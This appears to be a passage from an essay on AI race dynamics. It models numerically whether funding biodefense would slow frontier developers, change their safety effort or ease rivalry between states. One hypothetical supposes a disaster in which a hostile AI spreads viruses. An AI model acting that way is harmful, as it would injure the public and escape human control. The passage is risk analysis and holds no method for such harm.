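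Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race toward superintelligence to lead the race to the top, which induces other developers to do both. He thinks even the top of this race is far from safe enough. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience of recruitment, so it is hard to tell whether being ahead does more to speed up other developers or to draw them into the race to the top.

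### Would funding biodefense slow the race?

Biodefense would weaken one argument for moving quickly, that AI is needed to protect against engineered pandemics, but that argument is a small part of what developers say about their pace. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. Masks and vaccine factories would weaken only the second, and only slightly, because AI would then add a little less protection from disease.

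Gan's model gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, although it contains no background hazard. A company that might lose everything to a pandemic while it waits has an extra reason to hurry, which works like greater impatience. In the invented example, a biodefense program cuts the background hazard from 0.6 to 0.3 percent a year, or by 0.025 percentage points a month. Each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger it creates, which triples the effect on the incentive to hurry to 0.075 points. The total incentive was 8.3 points a month, so the program would remove less than 1 percent of it and leave the contest for the prize as strong as before.

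Biodefense could also reduce hostility slightly. If a government fears that a rival's superintelligence would protect only the rival's own citizens from pandemics, good defenses at home would make it less afraid of losing the race. Lowering *e* from 1 to 0.9 in the two-team example would cut the risk from 50 to 44 percent. Nobody has measured how much of the enmity between the United States and China comes from this fear, and military and commercial rivalry probably explain far more.

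Defenses could also have the opposite effect and make developers less careful. Suppose they made an AI disaster 10 percent less harmful, for instance because masks saved some people from a hostile AI's viruses. The two teams would have less to lose and would cut safety from 50 to 45 percent. The chance of disaster would rise to 55 percent, and the expected harm would fall only from 50 to 49.5 on the same scale. Real companies don't adjust their precautions this finely, so most of the benefit would probably survive, but a program could lose much of its value if developers cited it as a reason to relax.

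Biodefense funding helps more when rivals have already agreed to slow down. Development takes 51 months longer under Gan's common rule than in the race. At a background hazard of 0.6 percent a year, those months add a risk of about 2.5 percent, and a program that halved the hazard would cut this to about 1.3 percent. Governments that fear a pandemic during a long pause would then have less reason to break the agreement. The funding can't bring about that agreement, and in Gan's scenario the slowdown is worth having even without the funding.
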